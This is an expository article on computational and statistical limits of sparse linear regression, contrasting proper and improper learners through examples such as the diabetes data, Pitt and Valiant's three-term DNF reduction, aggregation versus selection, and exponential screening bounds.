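# Proper and improper learning in sparse linear regression: what is computationally hard, and what this means for algorithms that must output structured models

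## Sparse regression and the difference between proper and improper learning

Linear regression predicts a number, such as how far a disease will progress, from a weighted sum of other numbers called features. In sparse linear regression, only a few features have non-zero weights. Sparsity matters most when a data set has more features than observations. Ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error, can then fit the data perfectly and still predict badly, whereas a predictor that uses only a few features may do well. Finding the right few by checking every combination takes too long when there are thousands of features, and the fast methods in common use have good guarantees only for data that meets certain conditions.

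In sparse regression, a *proper* learner must return a sparse predictor, while an *improper* learner may return anything that predicts well, including a predictor that uses every feature. Most proofs that the task is computationally hard concern proper learners and do not automatically apply to improper ones.

### The model and a running example

Suppose there are n observations and d features. The feature values fill a table X with n rows and d columns, the design matrix, and the n outcomes form a list y. The model is

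y = Xw* + noise,

where w* is a vector of d coefficients, at most k of them different from zero, and the noise consists of random errors of typical size σ that have nothing to do with X. The analyst sees X and y and has to produce a vector ŵ to stand in for w*.

A standard test case comes from Efron, Hastie and colleagues (2004), in *Least Angle Regression*. They had ten measurements on each of 442 diabetes patients: age, sex, body mass index (bmi), average blood pressure (bp) and six quantities from a blood sample. The six go by the labels tc, ldl, hdl, tch, ltg and glu in *mplot* (2015), a guide to a software package for choosing variables; tc is total cholesterol, and ldl and hdl are its low-density and high-density parts. The outcome y is a score for how far the disease had progressed a year later. The first three patients look like this:

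| age | sex | bmi | bp | tc | ldl | hdl | tch | ltg | glu | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2 | 32.1 | 101 | 157 | 93.2 | 38 | 4 | 4.9 | 87 | 151 |
| 48 | 1 | 21.6 | 87 | 183 | 103.2 | 70 | 3 | 3.9 | 69 | 75 |
| 72 | 2 | 30.5 | 93 | 156 | 93.6 | 41 | 4 | 4.7 | 85 | 141 |

So n = 442 and d = 10. A sparse predictor with k = 4 might put weights on only bmi, ltg, bp and hdl, the first four features that the Lasso, the best-known fast method for sparse regression, selects on these data. A computer can fit all 210 sets of four in an instant, so this example is easy. Genetic data can have far more features. One data set in *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) records the activity of 12,625 genes in the brain tissue of 30 patients, and the task is to predict each patient's age. There are about 10^15 ways to pick four of those genes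 and about 3 × 10^34 ways to pick ten.

Sparsity is an assumption, and nobody knows the true k for the diabetes data. Using a method that adds features one at a time, *New explanations and inference for least angle regression* (2026) estimates that five steps have a real correlation with the outcome, but other methods give different answers.

### Predicting, estimating and selecting

Efron and colleagues describe two hopes for the model in the diabetes study, that it would make accurate predictions for future patients and that its form would suggest which factors matter. Theorists split the second hope into two, which gives the three standard measures of success in *Sparse PCA from Sparse Linear Regression* (2018).

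Predicting well means making the prediction error small:

(1/n) · ‖Xŵ − Xw*‖²

This is the squared difference between the predictions of ŵ and those of w*, averaged over the n observations. It compares Xŵ with Xw* rather than y, so it does not include the noise in the outcomes. Estimation is stricter and requires each coefficient of ŵ to be close to that of w*. Support recovery, or variable selection, requires the non-zero entries of ŵ to be in the same positions as those of w*.

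The blood measurements tc and ldl show how much these goals can differ. Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression*, report a correlation of 0.90 between them and observe that when both enter a Lasso model, their coefficients grow quickly in opposite directions and their contributions largely cancel. If both features are scaled to variance 1, raising the coefficient of tc by c and lowering that of ldl by c moves the coefficient vector by a squared distance of 2c². The predictions change by c times the difference between the features, so their mean squared change is 2(1 − 0.90)c² = 0.2c², a tenth of the squared distance moved by the coefficients. At a correlation of 0.999 the fraction would be a thousandth, and if ldl were an exact copy of tc, the predictions would not change.

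If two columns of X are identical, no method, however slow, can determine how to divide the weight between them or which one belongs in the model. Prediction doesn't suffer, because either column gives the same predictions. Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014) use duplicated columns to make this point in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*. Duplicated columns violate the usual technical conditions on X but don't affect whether a good sparse predictor exists.

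Theory on the computational hardness of sparse regression focuses mainly on prediction error. Exhaustive search over sets of features has a good prediction guarantee for every design matrix, so any remaining difficulty must be computational. Failure to estimate the coefficients or select the relevant features may instead be purely statistical, in which case more computation would not help.

### What the learner may return

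For the class of linear predictors with at most k non-zero coefficients, a proper learner must return a member of the class. A semi-proper learner must return a sparse predictor but may use somewhat more than k features. *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression* (Buhai, Ding and Tiegel, 2024) allows it to exceed k by any factor that grows more slowly than every fixed power of d, the total number of features. An improper learner may return any predictor that a computer can evaluate efficiently, which in regression usually means a dense vector with weights on all d features.

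On the diabetes data with k = 4, a proper learner could return weights on bmi, ltg, bp and hdl. A semi-proper learner might use six features, and an improper one could run ordinary least squares on all ten features.

An improper learner may output a predictor of any form, but under the general definition of learning that Zhao (2026) gives in *From Approximation to Emergence*, it must still come within a small margin of the best predictor in the original class. Any valid answer from a proper learner is also valid for an improper one, so improper learning is never harder than proper learning. An algorithmic result is therefore stronger if the algorithm is proper, and a hardness result is stronger if it also covers improper learners. A hardness proof that covers only proper learners leaves open the possibility that an improper learner is efficient. Buhai and colleagues point to learning tasks,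 with three-term Boolean formulas as the textbook case, that are intractable for a proper learner under standard assumptions but that an improper learner can solve quickly.

### Samples, running time and the gap between them

The sample complexity of a task is the number of observations a learner needs to reach a given error with high probability. It depends on what one assumes about X. Under *fixed design*, the table is given and only the noise is random, so a guarantee has to hold even for a difficult table. Under *random design*, each row is drawn independently from some distribution, typically a Gaussian with unknown correlations among the features. The 442 patients fit either description, depending on whether one cares about those patients or the population they came from. In the second case, it also makes sense to measure prediction error on new patients. Random design looks easier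 because an adversary can't choose the table, so a hardness result for it is more surprising.

An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its running time stays below some fixed power of n, d and k. If the time grows like d², doubling the number of features quadruples it, which is tolerable. Best subset selection runs least squares on every set of k features and keeps the best fit. Its running time grows like dᵏ, which is not polynomial because the exponent rises with k. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, there are nearly 3 × 10^33 sets to try, and a machine that fitted a billion per second would need around 10^17 years.

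According to Buhai and colleagues, when computing time is unlimited, a number of samples proportional to k log(d/k) is necessary and sufficient for a prediction error of 0.01. Every known efficient algorithm that makes no further assumptions about the data needs a number proportional to d. In the example just given, ignoring constant factors, these are about 70 and 10,000 samples.

The difference between the two numbers is a computational-statistical gap. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe the usual picture as three regimes. The task is impossible with fewer than about 70 samples and easy with more than about 10,000. They call the regime in between hard, because the data contain enough information but no known efficient algorithm can extract it.

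The lower threshold is proven, but the upper one is only the best known result, and a better algorithm would lower it. Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos (2025) stress in *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* that once k grows, even slowly, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always succeed with substantially fewer than d samples.

### Hard in the worst case and hard on average

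Arguing that no better algorithm exists requires a theory of hardness. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, though for many of them solutions seem slow to find. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nearly all researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven.

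Researchers show that a problem B is hard by giving a reduction from a problem A that is already believed to be hard. A reduction is a fast procedure that rewrites any instance of A as an instance of B, so that a solution to B can be turned back into a solution to A. A fast algorithm for B would then solve A fast as well. Buhai and colleagues note that this also has a positive side, since anyone who finds a better algorithm for B also gets one for A.

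NP-hardness is a worst-case notion. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm solves an NP-hard problem on every input, but one may still succeed on nearly all the inputs that arise in practice. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, illustrates the difference with cliques, groups of members in a network who are all linked to one another. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary network is NP-hard. In the random version of the problem, a coin flip decides whether each pair of members is linked, and a clique is then planted by linking everyone in a randomly chosen group. In a network of a million members, exhaustive search can find a planted clique of little more than 40. The known efficient algorithms need one of roughly 1,000, but they work at that size even though the general problem is NP-hard.

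Average-case hardness means that efficient algorithms fail on typical inputs from a stated distribution. This is the relevant notion for random design, but it is much harder to establish than worst-case hardness. Wein explains that no current technique derives it from P ≠ NP for statistical problems of this kind. Researchers instead reduce from problems such as planted clique, which no one has solved efficiently despite decades of attempts, or prove that a broad family of algorithms fails. This evidence is weaker than an NP-hardness proof, and Maleki and colleagues caution that the different approaches can give different predictions for the same problem.

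A sparse regression problem can be hard because of the design matrix X, w*, or an unlucky match between the two. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that for practically any X, if the k relevant features are chosen at random from the d available, an efficient algorithm predicts well from a number of samples polynomial in k and log d. In any hard instance, the relevant features must therefore be chosen to suit X.

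### Why anyone would insist on a sparse output

Improper learning lets the algorithm output any predictor, which might make the task easier, so it is often the right choice for someone who only wants forecasts. There are three common reasons to require a sparse model instead.

The most obvious reason to require a sparse predictor is the cost of measurement. A predictor that uses bmi, bp and ltg needs one blood value from each new patient, while a dense predictor needs all six. A clinic's fixed budget for tests limits k, and the clinic cannot use a model that exceeds this limit, however accurate it is.

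People may also need to inspect the model. A doctor can read four weights, check whether their signs make sense, and object to a feature that does not belong, which nobody can do with 12,625 weights.

Another reason to want a sparse model is scientific understanding. Efron and colleagues write that simpler models are preferable for the insight they give into how the outcome and features relate, and Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, lists the search for a disease's genetic markers among the leading uses of sparse methods. This reason is the most ambitious and the least secure, because it requires the *right* features, not just a few that predict well. On the diabetes data, methods tend to agree on bmi, ltg and bp but differ on the fourth feature. The Lasso selects hdl, forward stepwise regression (which keeps adding whichever feature improves the fit most) selects tc,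 and ranking features by partial correlation (their correlation with the outcome after adjusting for all the others) gives sex.

Selecting features by how well they fit also makes chance findings look real. Hesterberg and colleagues calculate that if ten candidate features are all unrelated to the outcome and the analyst keeps the best-fitting one, that feature will pass a standard 5% significance test about 40% of the time.

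A model that uses few features can be nearly as accurate as a larger one if the features are well chosen. In the gene study, the Lasso selected 36 genes and had a cross-validated error of 0.40. The elastic net, a relative of the Lasso that tends to keep correlated features together, used 85 genes and had an error of 0.34. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* also reports an error of 0.34 for a different way of ranking the genes, which used only 36. The exact figures deserve little weight because the study had only 30 patients, but the Lasso's higher error evidently did not come from the number of genes alone, since another model with 36 genes predicted better.

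Is it computationally hard in general to find a sparse linear model that predicts well, even when the data contain enough information to identify one? Does the difficulty go away if the algorithm may output any kind of predictor? If the output must be structured, as a short list of features or a small decision tree, what can an algorithm achieve with limited time and data?

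## What a free choice of output buys in time and in data

*Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) established the gap between proper and improper learners for three-term Boolean formulas, mentioned in the previous section. The result concerns yes-or-no rules, not regression, and the data contain no noise, so the argument fits on a page.

Suppose each example has d features x₁, …, x_d, each equal to 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and a label, positive or negative. A term is an AND of features, some of which may carry a NOT. A three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula is an OR of three terms. For example, a rule for referring patients to a specialist could be (smoker AND cough) OR (fever AND NOT vaccinated) OR (over 70 AND short of breath). The learner receives examples drawn from an unknown distribution and labeled by an unknown three-term DNF formula. With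 high probability, it must return a rule that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new examples. A proper learner must write its rule as a three-term DNF formula.

### Why three terms are hard to find

Pitt and Valiant reduce from graph colouring. A graph is a set of vertices with edges between some of them. A three-colouring gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph has a three-colouring is NP-hard.

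Suppose a graph has four vertices, the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, and one feature per vertex. Each vertex yields a positive example in which only its own feature is 0, and each edge yields a negative example in which only the features of its two endpoints are 0.

| Source | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vertex 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| vertex 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | positive |
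| vertex 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| vertex 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| edge 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | negative |
| edge 1–3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | negative |
| edge 2–3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | negative |
| edge 3–4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | negative |

Any three-colouring gives a formula that fits the table. Colour vertices 1 and 4 red, vertex 2 green and vertex 3 blue. For each colour, write down the AND of the features of all vertices that do *not* have that colour:

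(x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄)

The example for vertex 1 satisfies the red term, because that term leaves out the one feature the example sets to 0. The example for the edge 1–2 satisfies no term. For each colour, at least one end of the edge has a different colour, so the term for that colour contains a feature that the example sets to 0.

The reduction also needs the converse, that any three terms fitting the table give a colouring. Every vertex example makes at least one term true, so we can colour each vertex by the first term its example satisfies. Suppose vertices 1 and 2 share an edge and get the same colour. Then a single term is true both when only x₁ is 0 and when only x₂ is 0. That term can't contain x₁ or x₂, and it can't contain a NOT because no feature is 0 in both examples. It therefore stays true when x₁ and x₂ are both 0 and everything else is 1,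 which is the negative example for the edge 1–2. The formula would then accept an example it has to reject, so vertices 1 and 2 must have different colours.

Adding edges 1–4 and 2–4 joins every pair of vertices with an edge. The graph then needs four colours, so no three-term formula fits the ten examples.

A learner only has to be approximately accurate, but if examples are drawn uniformly from the eight rows and ε is below 1/8, even one wrong row makes the error too large. The learner will therefore probably return three terms that fit every row if the graph has a three-colouring. If the graph has none, no such terms exist. A fast proper learner would thus give a fast randomised test for three-colouring. Pitt and Valiant conclude that no such learner exists unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which hardly anyone believes.

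Pitt and Valiant also show that learning remains hard even if the learner may use a few more terms than the target formula has. Formulas with ten terms, for instance, are hard to learn even if the learner may use seventeen. The proofs rely on specially constructed distributions, though, and Pitt and Valiant point out that learning may still be feasible on more natural ones.

### Rewriting the rule as clauses

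The way round the obstacle, which Pitt and Valiant credit to Boppana, is to write the formula differently. Since (a AND b) OR c means the same as (a OR c) AND (b OR c), every three-term formula equals an AND of clauses, where a clause is an OR of three entries, one from each term. The formula for the coloured graph expands into 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 clauses. Most are redundant, and five remain:

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₁ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₄) AND (x₃ OR x₄)

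An AND of clauses is easy to learn. The learner starts with every possible clause of up to three entries and deletes each one that a positive example violates, ignoring the negative examples. The clauses of the true formula all survive, because every positive example satisfies them, so the learned rule never accepts a negative example. It can only err by rejecting a positive example because of a leftover clause. If a clause often caused this error, a training example would very likely have violated it, and the learner would have deleted it.

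On the colouring examples, this procedure ends with a rule equivalent to "at most one feature is 0". That rule fits the table for this graph and for any other graph on four vertices, including the one that needs four colours. Fitting the examples this way doesn't show how many colours a graph needs, so the hardness proof doesn't apply.

Learning with clauses instead of three-term formulas takes more data. A rule with error above ε agrees with n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). To rule out all bad candidates at once, n has to exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by ε. Each feature can appear in a term plainly, with a NOT, or not at all, so there are at most 27^d three-term formulas, and the sample size is of order d/ε. The number of possible clauses grows like d³, and a formula can include or omit each one, so the sample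 size is of order d³/ε. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 3,300 examples for three-term formulas and about 9 million for clauses.

### Exchanging data for time

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer treat this as a general method in *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time* (2012). If it is hard to find a good predictor in a class, the learner can instead search a larger class that contains the original class and is easier to search. The larger class increases the risk of overfitting, so the learner needs more data. If the extra amount is only polynomial, the result is an efficient algorithm for the original problem.

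Both sample sizes in the Boolean example are upper bounds. The colouring argument doesn't rule out a fast improper learner that needs only about d/ε examples, and the clause learner may need fewer than d³/ε, since the clauses of one example are far from independent.

Another of their examples, learning a ranking of d items from noisy comparisons of pairs, shows how such a gap can shrink. Searching all d! rankings for the best fit needs about d log d / ε² comparisons but takes an enormous amount of time. Learning a separate prediction for each pair takes little computation but needs about d² / ε² comparisons, and it is improper because the predictions may not be consistent with any ranking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also report a later algorithm that runs in polynomial time with about d log³ d / ε² comparisons, so most of the extra data was unnecessary.

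An exchange between data and time can be proved for an artificial problem built from a one-way permutation, a way of scrambling strings of d bits that is easy to carry out and hard to undo. Such permutations probably exist, and cryptography depends on similar assumptions. Each input consists of a string r and a scrambled string s. The label indicates whether the number of positions where r and the unscrambled s both have a 1 is odd. Each predictor in the class is built around one hidden string. It gives the correct label when s is the scrambled version of that string, and otherwise its output is a guess.

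With unlimited time, about 1/ε² examples are enough. The learner takes the most common s and searches all 2^d strings for the one that scrambles to s. A fast learner can't do this, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no fast learner succeeds with a number of examples proportional to log d. With about d/ε² examples, a fast learner no longer needs the hidden string. If a new r is the bitwise sum of two stored ones, its label is the sum of theirs, counting 1 + 1 as 0. With enough stored examples, nearly every new r is a sum of old ones, and the learner can work out its label by solving linear equations. It returns a list of past examples and an equation solver, which together are not a member of the class.

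They left open whether any natural problem provably has such a tradeoff. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013) addresses this question for a less artificial class, threshold rules on inputs with very few non-zero entries. It gives an efficient algorithm that uses about d²/ε² examples when inputs have at most three non-zero entries.

None of this means that freeing the output always helps, since some classes stay hard whatever the learner may return.

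### When choosing one candidate wastes data

In the examples so far, a freer choice of output reduces computing time but requires more data. But restricting the output can also greatly increase the amount of data needed, even when computing time is unlimited.

The simplest case has no features. The outcome y is +1 or −1, the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and the candidates are the constant predictors +1 and −1. Let +1 occur with probability (1 + γ)/2. A wrong prediction has a loss of 4, so predicting +1 has an expected loss of 2(1 − γ) and predicting −1 has an expected loss of 2(1 + γ). If γ is positive, predicting −1 instead of +1 adds 4γ to the expected loss.

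With γ = 0.1, the outcome is +1 in 55% of cases. A majority vote over n = 100 outcomes picks the wrong constant about 16% of the time, and each mistake adds 0.4 to the expected loss, so the average excess loss over the better constant is about 0.063. No other way of choosing does better if the learner must also handle the case where +1 occurs 45% of the time, because majority vote is the best test for telling the two cases apart. For larger n, the difficult values of γ are around 1/√n, where the average excess loss is about 0.63/√n.

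Now let the learner predict the mean of the n outcomes it has seen. This is a weighted average of the two constants and normally equals neither. Its expected loss on a new outcome is

(1 − γ²)(1 + 1/n),

which is about 1.00 for γ = 0.1 and n = 100, against 1.80 for the better constant. The mean does slightly worse than the better constant when γ is very close to 1, but subtracting 2(1 − γ) and maximising over γ shows that the difference never exceeds 1/(n(n + 1)). To guarantee a loss below 0.01 relative to the better constant, a learner that has to choose needs more than 4,000 outcomes, and the mean needs ten.

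The reason is that squared loss is curved, so the midpoint of two predictions has a smaller loss than the average of their two losses, by a quarter of the squared distance between them. Averaging two candidates therefore gains a lot when their predictions are far apart, and when they are close together, picking the wrong one does little damage.

The same thing happens with any number M of candidates. Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by mirror averaging*, call a method that always returns one of the candidates a selector. They prove that in the worst case every selector does worse than the best candidate by at least a constant times √(log M / n). In their construction, one candidate is better than the rest by an amount of that order. Measured performance is noisy, and the largest boost that noise gives any of the M candidates is about the same size, so an inferior candidate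 often scores best. *Optimal exponential bounds for aggregation of density estimators* (2014) extends the lower bound to estimating probability densities.

Juditsky and colleagues also show that a mixture can reduce the loss to order (log M)/n. After each observation, their procedure gives every candidate a weight that shrinks exponentially with its total loss so far. It then averages each candidate's weights over all rounds and uses these averages to combine the candidates' predictions. Similar weighting of sets of features is one way to reach the statistical limit in sparse regression. Audibert (2007), in *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule*, proves that no method can improve on this order in general.

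For outcomes between −1 and 1, Audibert guarantees that the mixture's loss is at most 8 log M/(n + 1), where M is the number of candidates and n the number of observations. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) gives a worst-case lower bound for selectors of √(⌊log₂ M⌋/(4n)), where the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 observations, the mixture's loss is at most 0.0055 and a selector's worst-case loss is at least 0.015, a modest difference. With a million observations, the figures are 0.000055 and 0.0015.

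These are averages over many possible data sets, and the loss on a single one can be larger. Audibert shows that the mixture still has a small chance of doing worse than the best candidate by an amount of order 1/√n. In the example with two constants, this happens if the less likely outcome has occurred more often than the other for almost the whole sample, so that the weights favour the wrong constant in nearly every round. The average stays low because the mixture beats both candidates on other data sets.

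Selectors do badly here because the true mean outcome, γ, lies between the two constants, so neither candidate is exactly right. If one were, a selector's excess error would also be only about (log M)/n. The sparse linear model of the previous section meets this condition because it assumes that w* is itself sparse. Best subset selection, which is a selector over sets of features, therefore still needs only about k log(d/k) samples.

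### Linear prediction with a non-linear output

Linear regression without sparsity has a similar gap when the relationship need not be linear and the features may have any distribution. The goal is to predict new outcomes nearly as well as the best linear predictor. Here a proper learner returns a linear function of any number of the features.

Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors*, study least squares with a limit on the length of the coefficient vector. Shamir conjectured in 2015 that this method was as good as any linear output could be when the features and outcomes are bounded. They refute this with a distribution on which its excess loss is of order d^(3/2)/n, for d features and n samples. Most rows of their data have many non-zero features, but a few have hardly any, and least squares overfits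 to those. A non-linear predictor achieves order d/n whatever the distribution of the features, so with 100 features the difference is about tenfold. It shrinks the ordinary least squares prediction towards zero at points that look unusual compared with the sample.

That comparison concerns one particular linear method, but Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression*, prove a limit that applies to all of them. With no restriction on the features, for every learner that returns a linear function and every sample size, there is a distribution on which the learner does little better than always predicting zero. This holds even with a single feature and bounded outcomes.

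A variant of one of their constructions shows why. Let the pair (x, y) be (1, 1) in 99% of cases and (10, 0) in the remaining 1%. A sample of 100 misses the rare case with probability 0.37 and then contains only (1, 1). A slope of 1 fits that sample exactly, but on the rare case it predicts 10 instead of 0, a squared error of 100, which adds 1 to the expected loss. A slope of one half has an expected loss of only 0.50. But the learner can't safely choose one half either, because the rare case may not exist, and then a slope of 1 has no loss while one half has a loss of 0.25. More data doesn't remove the problem, since for any sample size n there is a distribution with a rare case of probability 1/n at x = √n.

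The remedy is to fit ordinary least squares and clip its predictions to the range of plausible outcomes. With clipping at 1, the slope of 1 predicts 1 on the rare case instead of 10. The clipped function is no longer linear, but its expected loss is 0.01, far below that of the best straight line. Mourtada and colleagues prove that if the mean square of the outcome is at most m² at every value of the features, clipping at −m and m gives an expected excess loss of at most 8m²d/(n + 1).

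Their proof takes n + 1 observations and predicts each one from the other n. The difference between this held-out error and the error of a fit to all n + 1 depends on the observation's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted value at that point depends on the outcome observed there. The bound follows because the leverages add up to at most d and clipping keeps each squared error below 4m² on average.

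Clipping can still fail badly. A sample of 100 has about a 2% chance of containing four or more of the rare cases, and these lower the slope to 0.2 or less. The predictions at x = 1 are then much too low, and clipping can't raise them. The same happens for every n, so the chance of a serious failure does not vanish with more data. Mourtada and colleagues construct a more complicated non-linear estimator that avoids this problem, though its error bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

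Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy point to a parallel in logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. When predictions come one at a time and the coefficient vector has length at most b, a standard proper method has an error guarantee that grows like e^b. Other researchers proved that no proper method can have a guarantee that is polynomial in b and logarithmic in the number of rounds. An improper method has a guarantee that grows only like log b.

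For linear regression, the advantage of a non-linear output depends on rare, extreme rows that the learner can't anticipate. Mourtada and colleagues note that a learner with a linear output can reach a rate of order d/n if it knows the features' covariances in advance. Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy recall that ordinary least squares reaches the same rate without that knowledge when the features are Gaussian and the linear model is correct.

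## The estimators that reach the statistical limit

Rates of order d/n, like those at the end of the previous section, hold even when every feature matters. When only k features matter, the error can be as low as σ²k log(d/k)/n, up to a constant factor. Two estimators reach this level on every design matrix: best subset selection, which returns a sparse vector, and a weighted average over sets of features, which returns a dense one. The guarantees below assume Gaussian noise.

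### How much noise a fit absorbs

Suppose first that the analyst knows the k relevant features and runs least squares on those alone. Least squares projects y onto the subspace spanned by the k corresponding columns of X. Xw* lies in that subspace, so the projection leaves it unchanged, and Xŵ differs from Xw* only by the projection of the noise. The noise has an average squared length of nσ², spread evenly over n dimensions, so its projection onto k dimensions has an average squared length of kσ². Dividing by n gives a prediction error of σ²k/n. Rigollet and Tsybakov (2010), in *Exponential Screening and optimal rates of sparse estimation*, point out that this requires only Pythagoras' theorem. Correlations among the columns don't matter, because the error depends only on the dimension of the subspace.

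The same calculation applies to ordinary least squares on all d features. If n is at least d, the error is σ²d/n. If d is larger than n, the columns usually span all n dimensions, so the predictions reproduce y exactly and the error is σ², the noise variance.

Best subset selection has to find the k features, and it uses the same noisy outcomes to do so. Write e for the noise and Δ for Xŵ − Xw*. Since w* was one of the candidates, ŵ fits y at least as well as w* does:

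‖e − Δ‖² ≤ ‖e‖², and therefore ‖Δ‖² ≤ 2⟨e, Δ⟩,

where ⟨e, Δ⟩ is the inner product. The vector Δ lies in the span of the columns that ŵ or w* uses, of which there are at most 2k. Only the part of the noise inside that span contributes to the inner product. If Pe denotes this part, ⟨e, Δ⟩ is at most ‖Pe‖ · ‖Δ‖, and so

‖Δ‖² ≤ 4‖Pe‖².

For a span fixed in advance, ‖Pe‖² would be at most 2kσ² on average. But the algorithm chooses its features using the noisy data, so it may pick a set whose span captures much of the noise. The proof therefore bounds ‖Pe‖² for all sets at once. For a single subspace of dimension m, ‖Pe‖² exceeds σ²(m + 2√(mt) + 2t) with probability at most e^(−t). If N is the number of sets of k features, setting t = log N + 3 keeps the probability that the bound fails for at least one set below 5%. Since log N is of order k log(d/k), the prediction error is of order σ²k log(d/k)/n.

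With d = 1,000 features and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible feature sets, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 54. The error bound for best subset selection is about 805σ²/n, compared with 1,000σ²/n for ordinary least squares and 10σ²/n for an analyst who knows the right features. With a million features and the same k, the bound for best subset selection rises to only about 1,500σ²/n, while the error of ordinary least squares rises to 1,000,000σ²/n, provided there are enough samples to run it.

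Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over $\ell_q$-balls*, prove an error bound of 81σ²k log(d/k)/n for every design matrix. The constant is loose. At d = 1,000 and k = 10, the bound is about 3,700σ²/n, which is worse than ordinary least squares, so the result is mainly useful for showing how the error grows.

### Why no estimator does much better

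Raskutti and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some k-sparse w*, every estimator has an expected prediction error of at least

c · σ²k log(d/k)/(κ²n),

where c is a numerical constant and κ is the restricted condition number, here the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretching by X of unit vectors with at most 2k non-zero entries. When κ is bounded, this matches the upper bound up to a constant.

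The argument reduces estimation to identifying w* within a large collection of k-sparse vectors. The predictions of any two vectors in the collection differ by a mean squared distance of at least δ², so an estimator with error well below δ² could identify w*. The logarithm of the collection's size can be of order k log(d/k), and identifying one member takes about that much information. The data provide only about nδ²/σ². If δ² is a small multiple of σ²k log(d/k)/n, that is too little information, and every estimator must sometimes choose the wrong vector.

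This argument does not require the estimator to be sparse, so an improper learner faces the same statistical limit as a proper one. Any advantage it has must be computational.

The lower bound does not hold for every X. If all d columns are identical, the predictions depend only on the sum of the coefficients, and Raskutti and colleagues note that the achievable error is then of order σ²/n, however large d is. Strong dependence among features can thus make prediction statistically easier. Rigollet and Tsybakov similarly observe that the well-conditioned matrices theorists usually regard as favourable are the least favourable for the statistical limit. For n = d and orthogonal columns, they recall an exact asymptotic value for the best possible worst-case error, 2σ²k log(d/k)/n. At d = 1,000 and k = 10 this is about 92σ²/n, roughly nine times the error of 10σ²/n from estimating the coefficients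 when the relevant features are already known.

Best subset selection is again too slow. At a billion fits per second, fitting all 2.6 × 10²³ sets would take about eight million years, though exact solvers can skip most of the sets on some data. Ordinary least squares on 1,000 features and 10,000 samples takes about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations, which a laptop can finish in seconds.

### Averaging over every set of features

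An improper learner doesn't have to choose a set. It can fit least squares on every set S of features and average the resulting vectors ŵ_S, giving more weight to sets that are small and fit well. Rigollet and Tsybakov call their version Exponential Screening. They credit the use of exponential weights for sparse estimation to Dalalyan and Tsybakov, and the inequality behind their guarantee to Leung and Barron. The weight of a set is

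weight(S) = π(S) · exp(−‖y − Xŵ_S‖²/(4σ²) − |S|/2) / Z,

where |S| is the number of features in S and Z is the sum of the numerators over all sets, which makes the weights add up to 1. The output is the sum of weight(S) · ŵ_S.

The factor π(S), called the prior, is fixed before the data are seen and favours small sets. For sets smaller than the rank of X (the dimension its columns span), it is proportional to (|S|/(2ed))^|S|, where e ≈ 2.718. The set of all features has a prior of one half, and all remaining sets have a prior of zero. The term |S|/2 corrects for overfitting, because even a useless feature lowers the sum of squared residuals by σ² on average.

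Of two feature sets of the same size, one gets ten times the weight of the other if its sum of squared residuals is 9.2σ² lower. Larger sets have to fit much better to get the same weight. With d = 1,000, adding a tenth feature must lower the sum by about 23σ² to keep the weight unchanged. If the features are uncorrelated, the best of a thousand useless ones typically lowers it by only about 12σ², so sets that add a feature that fits only by chance get little weight.

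Rigollet and Tsybakov (2011), in *Sparse Estimation by Exponential Weighting*, explain where the exponential form comes from. Choosing weights over the sets to minimise the weighted average of their estimated errors puts all the weight on a single set, which is selection. Adding a penalty proportional to the weights' Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) changes the minimiser to the exponential formula, which spreads weight over many sets.

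Leung and Barron's inequality states that the expected error of the average is at most that of least squares on any single set S, plus (4σ²/n) · log(1/π(S)). The analyst doesn't need to know which set to compare with. Taking the truly relevant set gives a bound of

σ²k/n + (4σ²/n) · (k log(2ed/k) + log 4),

provided k is below the rank of X. This has the same order as the bound for best subset selection. At d = 1,000 and k = 10 it comes to about 267σ²/n. The procedure needs to know σ but not k. If no sparse vector is exactly right, the bound still holds relative to the best sparse approximation, with the approximation error added once and not multiplied by a constant. The previous section showed why a method that selects a single candidate can't match this.

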